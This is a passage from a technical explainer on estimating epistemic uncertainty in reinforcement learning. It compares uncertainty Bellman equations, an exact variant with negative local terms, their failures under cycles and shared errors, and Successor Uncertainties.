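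This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding variances, because the agents also chose actions differently. One drew at random, and the other used a bonus that grew with the logarithm of time. O'Donoghue and colleagues tuned the size of the bonus, but this scaled both actions' bonuses equally, so the chain's bonus was still √10 times the other action's after equal numbers of tries.

The same problem arises when an agent is optimistic about a whole environment at once. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) compares optimism with posterior sampling. An optimistic agent considers every statistically plausible environment and acts as if it were in the most rewarding one. A posterior sampling agent draws one plausible environment and acts optimally for it. In the chain, if the plausible range is set separately for each reward, the optimistic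 agent assumes all ten rewards are at the top of their ranges, which is very unlikely. In a random draw, some will be high and others low.

Regret proofs also have to avoid this compounding. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, report that one earlier analysis handled the uncertainties of the H steps separately, and its regret bound was a factor of √H larger than the best possible for environments whose rules stay the same throughout an episode. For environments whose rules can change from step to step, they use the Bellman recursion to control the variance of the difference between sampled and true values, and prove that posterior sampling achieves the best possible worst-case growth rate of regret, up to logarithmic factors. Their result holds for any prior, including priors that link different states.

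However, adding bonuses doesn't always lead to poor regret. Goo and Hong note that UCBVI, an algorithm that uses bonuses, also reaches the best worst-case rate. Its bonuses depend on how much the value varies between possible next states, and a lemma in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) helps to explain why that works. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100. The standard deviation of the next state's value is then at most 50. The lemma shows that the discounted sum of these standard deviations can't exceed about 712, whereas the limit of 50 on each one implies only that the sum can't exceed 5,000. The proof uses Sobel's equation, which shows that the one-step variances add up to the variance of the return. That variance is limited, so the one-step variances can't all be large at once.

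So the √H penalty in the chain comes from simple bonuses, and better ones can avoid its effect on worst-case regret. An exploring agent needs only bonuses that lead it to the right places often enough. But measuring how unsure the agent is about a particular value requires a number on the right scale, and in the chain only the sum of variances provides it.

### A local uncertainty that depends on what is at stake

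In ν, the factor Q_max² treats every uncertain transition as if the best and worst possible values depended on it. Zhou and colleagues use the agent's own value estimates instead. In the notation of Luis and colleagues, their local uncertainty is

w(s,a) = Var[R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V̄(s′)]

where R and P vary across the posterior and V̄(s′) is the posterior mean value of the next state. The derivation applies the law of total variance, conditioning on the reward and transition probabilities at (s,a). The variance that comes from these local quantities is exactly w. Jensen's inequality then bounds only the variance that comes from later states. The recursion keeps the same form, with w in place of ν, and its solution is still an upper bound on the posterior variance. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the original bound under the same assumptions.

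Because transition probabilities add up to 1, adding the same amount to the value of every next state doesn't change w. Only differences between those values count. If there are two possible next states, the reward is known, and p is the uncertain probability of reaching the first, then

w = Var(p) × (V̄₁ − V̄₂)²

The table shows both local uncertainties when p has the Beta(2,2) posterior from the payout example, with variance 0.05, and Q_max is 100.

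| Mean values of the two next states | w | ν |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and −100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 and 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 60 and 50 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

The second row is the payout example. The posterior variance of the value there is 500, so w is exact and ν is four times too large.

The difference between the bounds grows with the horizon. Zhou and colleagues compared them on a chain in which, at each state, one action either earned a reward of 1 and continued the episode or ended it with no reward, with both possibilities equally likely. The other action always ended the episode, and the policy chose between the two actions at random. With ten steps, Q_max = 10 and independent uncertainty at each state, the posterior variance for trying to continue from the start of the chain is 0.51. The bound based on w is 0.59, and the bound based on ν is about 134. Luis and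 colleagues cite experiments by Markou and Rasmussen in which the original equation's overestimates increased regret in small exploration problems.

The tighter bound requires a value estimate to compute w, so errors in V̄ will distort w. Zhou and colleagues prove that solving the equation iteratively still gives the right answer if the estimates of w converge to the correct values. Their practical algorithm uses five neural networks trained to predict the next state and reward, plus another that estimates values. At each step of a simulated trajectory, the algorithm takes each of the five predictions and adds the predicted reward to γ times the estimated value of the predicted next state. The variance of the five totals is the local uncertainty. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step, repeatedly multiplying the running sum by γ² and adding the local uncertainty of the step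 before. Even wide disagreement among the five networks about the next state adds almost nothing to the sum if the predicted states have similar values and rewards.

In two simple simulated environments where a point moves through space, Zhou and colleagues divided the actual error in each value by its estimated uncertainty. Once the value network had trained for long enough, the ratios roughly followed a standard normal distribution, as they should if the uncertainties are the right size. But the environments and the policy were deterministic, so the test didn't include the kind of known randomness that made the bound ten times too large at the junction.

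They also used the estimate to train a simulated running robot. The agent made smaller policy changes where its values were uncertain, and sought uncertain regions when collecting new data. After 200,000 real steps, its average return was 852, with a standard deviation of 21 across runs. The same algorithm without either use of uncertainty averaged 449, with a standard deviation of 226. This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, although some of the comparisons used as few as three random seeds, and this one doesn't compare w with ν.

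### Mixing uncertainty into the reward

*EUBRL*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes a different approach. It has no separate equation for uncertainty. Instead, it changes the reward at each step to

(1 − P_U) × r̄ + P_U × E

where r̄ is the posterior mean reward, E is the local epistemic uncertainty, and P_U is E divided by its largest possible value. The agent then solves the ordinary Bellman equation with this reward and the posterior mean transition probabilities.

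The weighting is meant to stop the agent from trusting early reward estimates. Suppose that E is 1/√n after n visits, with a maximum of 1, and that an action with a true mean reward of 2 returns 5 on the first try. If the estimate is the average reward so far, adding E as a bonus gives 6 after this visit. Under EUBRL, P_U is 1, so the high first reward has no effect and the modified reward is 1. After 100 visits, if the average has settled at 2, adding the bonus gives 2.1 and EUBRL gives 1.81.

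*EUBRL* proves that the agent's regret over T steps grows no faster than about

√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5

for S states and A actions, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T. This matches the best possible worst-case rate once T reaches about S³A/(1 − γ), which is 200,000 steps for ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99. A companion result limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than a chosen amount worse than the best one. Both results extend to a class of Bayesian priors that includes Dirichlet priors for transitions combined with normal priors for rewards. The bound on regret at each step also contains a term that P_U reduces, so the guarantee is at least as good as it would be without the weighting. That is a statement about the bound, and an agent with an ordinary bonus could still do as well in practice.

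In a five-state chain, an easy benchmark, EUBRL collected an average total reward of 3,473 over 500 runs, with a standard error of 16. This was slightly more than the 3,462 collected by a method that simply adds a 1/√n bonus. The advantage was larger on harder problems, including a noisy version of DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must keep moving towards a distant treasure despite a small penalty for each step. A variant of EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved this problem in every run, at every size tested. The experiments did not include an agent based on the uncertainty Bellman equation, so they don't show which approach explores better.

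EUBRL does carry uncertainty backwards, since E is part of the reward. But E is built from square roots of variances, so it adds up along a path in the same way that overstated the chain's uncertainty by a factor of √H. The value also combines E with the expected reward, so a high value could mean that the agent expects a large reward or that it expects to be very unsure. An operator who wanted to stop the agent only in the second case couldn't distinguish the two from the value alone.

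*EUBRL* also proves that the method can fail if its prior is confidently wrong. In the proof, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, and its prior combines a mistaken estimate with very little uncertainty. With high probability, the agent keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. The uncertainty Bellman equation does not prevent this, because ν and w come from the same kind of posterior. If a prior wrongly treats the room at the end of the corridor as known, the local uncertainty there is close to zero, and the equation carries almost nothing back to the door.

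## How can the posterior variance be computed exactly?

At the junction from the previous section, the agent has a known 10% chance of entering the uncertain room and otherwise enters an empty one. The posterior variance of its value there is 1, but the uncertainty Bellman equation gives 10, whether the local uncertainty is ν or w. The equation would give the right answer if the local uncertainty at the junction were −9, and Luis and colleagues found a general formula for the local uncertainty that gives this value. A negative value seems absurd, because the agent knows everything about the junction itself and a variance can't be negative, but with this formula the solution of the equation is exactly the posterior variance.

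Luis and colleagues cite the higher regret reported in Markou and Rasmussen's 2019 workshop paper, *Bayesian Methods for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Tabular Problems*. That result came from the original bound, which is based on ν. Zhou and colleagues removed the part of the excess that came from Q_max, and the junction shows the part that remains.

### A derivation without an inequality

Like the bounds, the exact equation requires that no state recur within an episode and that the agent's uncertainties about different states be independent. For now, we also assume that the agent knows the rewards.

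Take one environment from the posterior, with transition probabilities p, and let V_p(s′) be the value of next state s′ in that environment. Let M_p be the average of V_p(s′) over the actions and next states that can follow from s. By the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of s is the expected immediate reward plus γM_p. Since the agent knows the reward, all the uncertainty is in M_p:

U(s) = γ² Var[M_p] = γ² (E[M_p²] − E[M_p]²)

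At this point the earlier proofs used Jensen's inequality. Luis and colleagues instead rewrite both squares, using the fact that the square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance. Within the sampled environment, this gives

M_p² = E_{s′∼p}[V_p(s′)²] − Var_{s′∼p}[V_p(s′)]

For the posterior mean transition probabilities p̄ and the posterior mean values V̄, it gives

E[M_p]² = E_{s′∼p̄}[V̄(s′)²] − Var_{s′∼p̄}[V̄(s′)]

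The assumptions make the value of a next state independent of the probability of reaching it. The posterior average of M_p is therefore just the average of V̄ under p̄, and the squared values V_p(s′)² can also be averaged using the weights p̄. When we subtract one expression from the other, the squared values combine into E[V_p(s′)²] − V̄(s′)², which is the posterior variance at the next state. The result is

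U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² E_{s′∼p̄}[U(s′)]

with the local uncertainty

u(s) = Var_{s′∼p̄}[V̄(s′)] − E_p[Var_{s′∼p}[V_p(s′)]]

This is Theorem 1 of Luis and colleagues. The factor γ² multiplies u because u concerns the values of next states, which are one step ahead. If the rewards are also uncertain, and independent of the transitions and of each other, we add their variance at s to the right-hand side. In the corridor, the reward variance is 100 in the room and u is zero everywhere, so the answer doesn't change.

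Both parts of u are one-step variances like those in Sobel's equation for the variance of returns. The first, Var_{s′∼p̄}[V̄(s′)], is the variance Sobel's equation would use if p̄ were the true environment. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the one-step variance in each plausible environment, averaged over the posterior. The exact equation therefore subtracts expected return variance from total variance, as in the payout example, but one step at a time.

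### What the upper bound leaves out

Luis and colleagues also prove, as Theorem 2, that u = w − g, where w is the local uncertainty of Zhou and colleagues and g is the gap term:

g(s) = E_p[Var_{s′∼p}[V_p(s′) − V̄(s′)]]

The difference V_p(s′) − V̄(s′) is the error in the agent's mean estimate for state s′ if p is the real environment. The gap term measures how much that error varies across possible next states. It is an average of variances, so it can't be negative, and u can't exceed w. Replacing u with w in the recursion therefore can't lower the solution at any state, which is another way to prove that Zhou and colleagues' solution is an upper bound.

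At the junction, the error is either +10 or −10 if the agent enters the uncertain room, and zero if it enters the empty one. The variance of this error over next states is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. The agent knows the transition probabilities, so w is zero and u is −9. The equation then gives −9 + 0.1 × 100 = 1, which is the correct posterior variance.

Luis and colleagues say the gap vanishes only when no epistemic uncertainty remains, or when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. That is a fair summary for a whole environment, but at a single state the gap can also vanish in other cases. If both exits from the junction led to the same uncertain room by different routes, the agent's error would be the same whichever way it went, so averaging over the exits would not reduce the uncertainty. The gap would be zero despite the random junction, and the variance would equal the upper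 bound of 100.

The upper bound also equals the exact variance when the environment and policy are deterministic, but for a different reason. Suppose only one possible next state, s′, has an uncertain value. It contributes U(s′) times the posterior mean of p² to the current state's variance, where p is the probability of moving to s′. The upper bound uses the posterior mean of p instead. In the deterministic case, p is either 0 or 1, so p² = p and the two means are equal, even if the agent doesn't know which state comes next.

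The excess can build up over several steps. Suppose an agent must pass ten junctions before reaching the uncertain room. At each one it has a known 90% chance of continuing, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. With γ = 1, the variance at the first junction is 0.9²⁰ × 100, or 12.2, while the bound is 0.9¹⁰ × 100, or 34.9. If the chance of continuing is 50%, the bound is 1,024 times the variance, although both numbers are then small.

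An operator who used the bound to decide when to stop an agent couldn't correct for this by raising the threshold, because the size of the error depends on how much known randomness lies between the agent and whatever it is unsure about. The bound is ten times too large at the junction but exact in the corridor, so a higher threshold might let the agent through the door.

### An example with four possible environments

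Luis and colleagues illustrate the two equations with a small process in which the agent has no choices. Two transition probabilities are unknown. The probability δ is either 0.7 or 0.6, and β is either 0.5 or 0.4. All four combinations are equally likely.

The following process reproduces the reported numbers. From state s₀, the agent moves to state s₂ with probability δ and otherwise gets nothing. From s₂, it collects a reward of 100 with probability β and otherwise gets nothing. Without discounting, the value of s₂ is 100β, which is 50 or 40, with a mean of 45 and a variance of 25. The value of s₀ is δ × 100β.

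| δ | β | Value of s₂ | Value of s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 24 |

The four values of s₀ have a mean of 29.25. Their variance is 15.7, which a correct method has to produce. Here are the terms of the two equations.

| | s₂ | s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Local uncertainty w | 25 | 5.06 |
| Gap term g | 0 | 5.63 |
| Exact local uncertainty u | 25 | −0.56 |
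| Upper bound (solution with w) | 25 | 21.3 |
| Posterior variance (solution with u) | 25 | 15.7 |

At s₂, the agent is unsure of β but knows what each outcome is worth, so the gap is zero and both methods are correct. At s₀, w is the variance of δ (0.0025) times the squared difference between the mean values of the next states (45²). This gives 5.06, which is correct. The error comes from the next step, where the recursion adds the variance at s₂ multiplied by the mean of δ (0.65). This adds 16.25 and brings the bound to 21.3, about 36% too high.

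The correct multiplier is the mean of δ², which is (0.49 + 0.36)/2 = 0.425. With it, s₂ contributes 10.6, and the sum is 15.7. The exact equation keeps the multiplier of 0.65 so that it still has the form of a Bellman equation, and subtracts the resulting excess, 5.63, from w in the local term. Since 5.63 is larger than w, the local uncertainty is slightly negative.

The gap term works whether the next states' uncertainties are independent or shared, because it compares the errors within each sampled environment. Weighting each next state by the mean of p² would be simpler, but it works only if those uncertainties are independent. Two next states that lead to the same uncertain room share its uncertainty, so their errors don't cancel.

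### Negative local uncertainty and what clipping does

A negative u means that the state's randomness averages over futures the agent is unsure about, and that this averaging removes more uncertainty than the state adds. Luis and colleagues call u a "relative" local uncertainty. As long as the assumptions hold and the agent calculates every term correctly, U is a variance and can't be negative, so the uncertainty arriving from later states is always large enough to offset a negative u.

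Estimation error can easily upset that balance. Suppose the room beyond the junction has a bell-shaped posterior with variance 100. The agent takes this variance directly from its posterior, but estimates the gap term at the junction from five sampled environments. About 35% of the time, the five sampled values of the room would have a variance above 111, making the estimated gap exceed 10 and the computed variance at the junction negative. An agent that adds a multiple of √U to its value estimates, as theirs does, would then be taking the square root of a negative number.

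Even with no sampling error, a failure of the assumptions can have the same effect. In the extended version of their work, Luis and colleagues require every environment in the posterior to be free of cycles, and they acknowledge that a Dirichlet prior, an ordinary choice, violates this assumption. A Dirichlet prior over all states gives some probability to every transition, including a return to a state the agent has already left, so the violation occurs even if the real environment has no cycles.

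They fix this by clipping the local uncertainty, replacing u with zero wherever it is negative. Clipping can only raise u, and it never raises u above w, because w is never negative. The clipped solution therefore lies between the posterior variance and Zhou and colleagues' bound. It is still an upper bound on the variance when the assumptions hold, but it is no longer exact. In the four-environment example it gives 16.25 at s₀, which is less than 4% too high.

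At the junction, however, clipping turns −9 into zero, which is also the value of w, so the clipped answer is 10 and the whole improvement is lost. Clipping limits the correction to at most w, so the clipped correction helps least where the agent knows the probability of each next state but not the states' values. When the assumptions fail, clipping still prevents negative answers, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

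### What the exact equation costs

The local uncertainties ν and w are easier to calculate than u because they need at most one set of mean values for later states. To calculate u, the agent must also know how the values of the next states vary together across the plausible environments. But if it had the complete distribution of those values, it could calculate their variance directly, without an uncertainty Bellman equation.

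In practice, Luis and colleagues estimate the local uncertainties u by sampling N environments and solving the ordinary Bellman equation in each. They also solve one equation for the mean values and one for U, for a total of N + 2. The upper bound requires solving two equations, and taking the variance of the N sampled values directly requires N + 1. The equation for U is exact, but the answer computed from five samples is still an estimate, and it takes slightly more computation than the direct sampling that the first uncertainty Bellman equation was meant to avoid.

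The extra step might help when the agent has only a few samples, because taking their variance directly gives a rough estimate. Luis and colleagues hypothesize that estimates of the local terms, which are usually small, are less sensitive to the number of samples. This seems plausible, since the recursion adds up many local estimates and some of their errors should cancel.

How the agent computes u can also matter. At s₀ in the example, the original definition subtracts 461.25 from 460.69 to get −0.56, so a 1% error in either number would be about eight times the size of the result. Writing u as w − g means subtracting 5.63 from 5.06, which is much less sensitive to such errors. Luis and colleagues compared three expressions for u that are equal under the assumptions but differ when a Dirichlet prior violates them. The agents' regret was similar with all three, and the researchers chose w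 − g as the default.

Even an exact variance only partly describes the agent's uncertainty. A room worth +10 or −10 with equal probability has a variance of 100, and so does a room with a 1% chance of being worth −99.5 and a 99% chance of being worth about +1. An operator might well accept one and refuse the other. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, which includes the exact equation, Luis Goncalves (2025) also learns the whole distribution of a policy's value, because it allows a wider range of objectives than the mean and variance alone.

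### Does the smaller estimate help an agent explore?

Luis and colleagues tested the exact equation in two small environments where the agent could store its estimates in a table. In each episode, it chose the policy that maximised the mean value plus λ√U, with λ = 1. They compared three ways of estimating U: the exact equation, Zhou and colleagues' bound, and the variance of the sampled values. All three used five sampled environments, a discount factor of 0.99, Dirichlet priors for transitions and normal priors for rewards. A fourth agent used posterior sampling instead.

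DeepSea is a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/L, where L is the width of the grid, and only the bottom-right cell gives a positive reward, of 1. The agent reaches that cell only if it goes right at every step. In a 40-by-40 grid, an agent that chose at random would get there about once in 550 billion episodes.

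Each method ran for 1,000 episodes with five random seeds, on grids with widths from 10 to 40. The agent using the exact equation had the lowest total regret at every size and was the first to find the reward regularly. All three agents that used a variance estimate learned faster than the posterior sampling agent. The exact equation did well even with two sampled environments, whereas the direct variance estimate improved with more samples.

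It is a little surprising that the exact equation beat the upper bound here, because DeepSea is deterministic. If an agent considered only deterministic environments and followed a deterministic policy, the gap would be zero and both methods would give the same answer. But the Dirichlet prior also allows random environments. For a 30-by-30 grid, it carries as much weight as 30 observations of each action. Luis and colleagues counted every real transition 30 times to speed up learning, so after one visit the agent gives the observed next state a probability of only about one half, and after ten visits about 0.91. Many of the environments it considers plausible are random, and the gap term corrects for this randomness, which the real grid doesn't have. The test shows a benefit with this prior, which is a common one, but it is weak evidence about environments that really are random.

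There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. In DeepSea, Luis and colleagues clipped u at −0.05 instead of zero because this improved performance. They justified this by saying that the grid has no cycles, but their extended paper makes clear that the posterior does. They also found that regret increased with λ for every method. Since the exact equation gives smaller variances than the bound, an agent using it at the same λ has less incentive to explore, and this alone could explain some of its advantage. However, the exact equation had the best overall performance across the values of λ they tried.

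The second environment, 7-room, has both random transitions and cycles. Its seven connected rooms contain 181 states, and the agent starts in the centre of the middle room. Each move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The starting cell gives a reward of 0.01, a cell in the left-most room gives 0.1 and a cell in the right-most room gives 1. Episodes last 40 steps, and an agent that reaches the right-most reward stays there until the end. An agent that settles for one of the smaller rewards can therefore miss much of the available reward.

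Over 5,000 episodes and ten random seeds, with u clipped at zero, the agent using the exact equation again had the lowest regret. It did significantly better than posterior sampling, which earlier work had found to be stronger than optimistic methods in such environments. The agent using the variance of the sampled values did much worse than either agent with an uncertainty Bellman equation. Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger variance estimates, which took more episodes to shrink.

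But those larger estimates may have been closer to the truth. Taking the variance across sampled environments is valid even when an environment has cycles, and using only five samples makes the estimate imprecise but not too high on average. The exact equation is guaranteed to hold only if the agent can never return to a state, so it may have underestimated the posterior variance in the seven rooms. The agents collected different data, so their estimates aren't directly comparable. Nor can we tell from regret which estimate was more accurate, because an underestimate can help an agent stop exploring sooner. If an agent is supposed to call for help when its future is uncertain, the same underestimate could delay the call.

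## What happens when the same error recurs at several steps?

In the seven-room test, the agent could return to a cell it had left, which breaks an assumption behind the exact equation. If a single mistaken belief then affects the agent's rewards at several steps, the solution of an uncertainty Bellman equation can fall far below the posterior variance. This applies to both the exact equation and the two older ones, whose solutions are meant to be upper bounds.

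### Why the proofs need both assumptions

The derivations so far assume that the agent's errors about different states are independent and that no state recurs within an episode. For problems with no fixed end, the extended paper by Luis and colleagues also assumes that the agent reaches a final, absorbing state within a finite number of steps.

Together, the assumptions imply that the probability of moving to a state is uncorrelated with the value of that state:

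Cov[p(s′|s,a), V_p(s′)] = 0

If an agent can't return to s, it will only meet other states from s′ onwards, and its errors about those states are independent of its errors about s.

The recursion needs both assumptions, that the agent never revisits a state and that errors at different states are independent. If a robot never returns to a floor tile but all tiles are equally slippery, an error about the current tile is also an error about the tiles ahead. The same error also recurs if the tiles are unrelated but the robot drives in circles, because the current tile is then one of the tiles ahead. In both cases, the average of p times V differs from the product of their averages by a covariance, and the recursion has no term for it.

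### A loop with one unknown reward

The usual way to remove cycles is unrolling, which gives each state a separate copy for every step. Luis and colleagues call the no-cycles assumption "non-restrictive" for this reason. For a discounted problem with no fixed end, they suggest an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives 100 copies of each state when γ = 0.99.

Unrolling removes the cycles, but it breaks the independence assumption because all the copies of a state share the same unknown reward and transition probabilities.

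The smallest example is a single state with one action that always leads back to the same state. The agent knows this, but it doesn't know the mean reward m, which has posterior variance σ². The following derivation is made here and does not come from a published paper. By the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of the state is V = m + γV, so V = m/(1 − γ). Its posterior variance is therefore

σ² / (1 − γ)²

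The uncertainty Bellman equation gives U = σ² + γ²U, and so

U = σ² / (1 − γ²)

which is too small by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The table shows both numbers for σ² = 1.

| Discount factor | Posterior variance | Solution of the uncertainty Bellman equation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5.26 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 50.3 | 199 |

The agent's choice of local uncertainty makes no difference here. Because the transition is known and there is only one next state, the transition part of ν and the gap term are both zero, and all three versions of the equation become identical. The "upper bound" can therefore understate the uncertainty by a factor of 199 at a common discount factor.

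In the earlier chain of ten independent rewards, adding variances was correct, and adding standard deviations gave an answer that was too large by a factor of √10. In the loop, adding variances is wrong, and the discounted sum of the standard deviations, σ/(1 − γ), is exactly the standard deviation of the value. When the agent knows which states it will pass through, the sum of the standard deviations is never too small, however the errors are related, but the sum of the variances can be.

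Shared errors can also cancel. Suppose an agent knows that one of two boxes contains a prize of 10, thinks each equally likely, and plans to open both. The reward from each box has a variance of 25, so the equation gives a variance of 50 for the total if there is no discounting. But the total is certain to be 10, so its actual variance is zero.

An operator can't correct the error by choosing a different threshold, because U can be either too high or too low. A rule that stops the agent when U exceeds 75 would stop it at the room at the end of the corridor, where the posterior variance is 100. The same rule would let it enter the loop at γ = 0.99, where the posterior variance is 100 times larger.

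In the seven-room results, the variances that Luis and colleagues took directly from sampled environments were larger than the recursion's, possibly in part because they include this same effect. An agent that reaches the right-most reward with 20 steps left, and doesn't slip, collects the same unknown reward 20 times. At γ = 0.99, the posterior variance of the discounted total is about 332 times the variance of the mean reward, but the recursion gives about 17 times.

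### Counting visits separately at each step

One version of the copying argument works better. In their tabular analysis, O'Donoghue and colleagues keep a separate visit count for each state at each time step, as if the environment's rules could differ from one step to the next. Suppose an agent spends 100 episodes of ten steps in the loop, a single reward has a variance of 1, there is no discounting, and the prior is too weak to matter.

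The agent has seen 1,000 rewards, so the posterior variance of the mean reward is 0.001. The value is ten times the mean reward, so its variance is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With separate counts, each of the ten copies has 100 observations and a variance of 0.01. The copies' errors are independent because their estimates come from different observations, so the variances add up to the correct 0.1. If the agent had visited the state more often at some steps than at others, the sum would have been too large.

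The agent underestimates the variance when it pools its observations but still adds the variances. Each copy then has a variance of 0.001, and the sum is 0.01, which is ten times too small. The deep learning algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues pools this way because it keeps one record of past states for each action across all time steps. They acknowledge that their games contain cycles and that the algorithm is a heuristic there.

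However, separate counts for each step require much more data. An agent that has entered a room 1,000 times at step 3 has to treat it as new at step 7, and the 181 states of the seven-room environment become 7,240 over its 40 steps. Separate counts also don't help before there are any data, because the copies of a state then have only their shared prior, and adding ten prior variances again gives a tenth of the correct variance.

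### One draw or a new draw at every step

Uncertain transitions cause the same problem. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a static case, where the transition probabilities are drawn once and stay the same for the whole run, from a resampled case, where they are drawn again at every step. An agent that lacks data about a fixed environment is in the static case.

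In their example, an agent earns 1 at every step until it leaves the starting state. It stays there with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Only one state is uncertain, so independence between states holds automatically. But the agent can return to that state, and a high X makes a return more likely and the state more valuable.

When γ = 0.9 and X is static, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9X), which has a mean of 2.56 and a variance of 3.45. If X is instead redrawn at every step, the mean is 1.82 and the variance is 0.31. The exact uncertainty Bellman equation is correct in the resampled case, because the value after a return is independent of the current draw. In the static case, Zhou and colleagues' upper bound is 0.74, less than a quarter of the variance. The original bound, based on ν, is about 56 and still holds in this example, but only because its factor of Q_max²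 makes it so loose.

Resampling misdescribes the agent's ignorance, but it makes the mathematics much easier. Benyamine and colleagues note that in the static case, finding the policy with the best average value across several possible environments is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. In the resampled case, an ordinary Bellman recursion solves the problem.

Among summaries of an uncertain value that depend only on the value's distribution and satisfy some standard conditions, they find that a recursion of this kind can compute only three: the worst case, the best case and the average. It can't, in general, compute the value that the policy would exceed with 95% probability.

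### Errors shared between different states

An error can also recur when the agent never sees the same state twice. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an error in one weight changes many predictions. Luis and colleagues list this as one way practical methods violate their assumptions.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross ten stretches of carpet, and its network predicts the energy use on each stretch from the carpet's appearance. The stretches are different states, but they look alike, so the network makes the same error on all of them. If the energy use on each stretch has a posterior variance of 1, the total has a variance of 100 without discounting, whereas an uncertainty Bellman equation gives 10. Even if the correlation between any two errors is only 0.1, the total has a variance of 19, nearly twice what the equation gives.

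Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, prove a related result for the many methods that place a probability distribution over only the n weights of a network's last layer. If the network makes distinct predictions for more than n + 1 state-action pairs, and its value estimates at those pairs are inconsistent from one step to the next, then the mean and variance of its values are biased, whichever distribution over environments they are meant to represent. For a last layer with 512 weights, 514 such pairs are enough. Flennerhag and colleagues conclude that accurate value uncertainty needs a joint distribution over all the weights, which often takes too much computation.

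They instead measure disagreement about a single observed transition, by training several value functions and calculating the TD error of each, r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a). If the bias is the same at consecutive states, most of it cancels in the subtraction, and the bias in the variance is multiplied by (1 − γ)², which is 1/10,000 at γ = 0.99. The standard deviation of the TD errors is then an extra reward for a separate exploration policy. In the loop, this standard deviation is σ at every step, and its discounted sum is the correct σ/(1 − γ). But because the method adds standard deviations, it would overstate the uncertainty of the chain of independent rewards.

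### Keeping track of shared reward errors

A method that works for both the loop and the chain has to record which errors are shared. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*, do this for rewards. They describe each state and action by a list of features, φ(s,a), and assume that the mean reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights w. They then define the successor features ψ(s,a), which are the expected discounted totals of each feature along the agent's future path:

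ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γE[ψ(s′,a′)]

This is a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so an agent can learn ψ by TD learning. The value is the same weighted sum applied to the totals, Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀw, where ᵀ means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Bayesian linear regression on the observed rewards gives a posterior for w, with a matrix Σ that contains the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. The posterior variance of the value is then

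Var Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀ Σ ψ(s,a)

The loop needs only one feature, which equals 1 at every step. Its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) and Σ is σ², so the formula gives the correct variance, σ²/(1 − γ)². On the carpet, the total is 10 and the variance is 100, which is also correct. For the two boxes, the negative covariance between the rewards reduces the variance to zero.

With a separate feature for each state, ψ contains the expected discounted number of visits to each state, as in Mannor and colleagues' matrix formula. If state j has a reward variance of σⱼ² and errors at different states are independent, the difference from the uncertainty Bellman equation is easy to see:

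| Method | Contribution of state j to the variance |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty Bellman equation | σⱼ² × Σₜ γ²ᵗ Pr(agent is in j at step t) |
| Successor Uncertainties | σⱼ² × [Σₜ γᵗ Pr(agent is in j at step t)]² |

Successor Uncertainties adds the expected visits first and then squares the total. This raises the variance for a state the agent visits many times, as in the loop, and lowers it for a state the agent probably won't visit. At the junction before the uncertain room, it gives the correct variance of 1. The formula needs no gap term and never produces a negative local uncertainty.

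The method's main limitation is that it treats the transition probabilities as known. It uses the frequencies observed so far, and Janz and colleagues warn that this may underestimate the uncertainty. In the example with an unknown probability of staying, the reward is known to be 1, so the method gives a variance of zero instead of the correct 3.45. In the example with four possible environments, it would fix δ at its mean of 0.65. Even if we count the uncertain payout at s₂ as an uncertain reward, the variance at s₀ is 10.6 instead of the correct 15.7.

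The method is therefore a partial remedy, best suited to an agent that knows which states its actions lead to but not how rewarding those states are. With a neural network, the features and their totals are also learned estimates, and the formula ignores their errors.

### Why correct variances may not be enough for exploration

Janz and colleagues designed their method for exploration, and they also criticise the uncertainty Bellman equation on different grounds. Their argument is about Thompson sampling, in which the agent takes the action with the highest random draw. O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent makes a separate draw for each action at every step.

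Proposition 1 of the paper assumes that the sampled Q-values are independent across states and actions, and that within each state they are all distributed symmetrically around the same number. Under these assumptions, the agent carries out any given sequence of L actions with probability at most 2^−L. By symmetry, an action is as likely to have the lowest draw in its state as the highest, and it can't have both, so its chance of having the highest is at most one half. Since the draws are independent, these chances multiply over the L steps.

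The proof doesn't depend on the sizes of the variances, so the result would hold even if every variance were exactly right. The chance of completing a sequence of 20 actions is less than one in a million per episode, no better than choosing between two actions at random at each step. The assumption of equal means is realistic early on, when the agent has found no rewards. Starting all estimates too high can break the symmetry, but Janz and colleagues argue that this advantage soon fades during neural network training.

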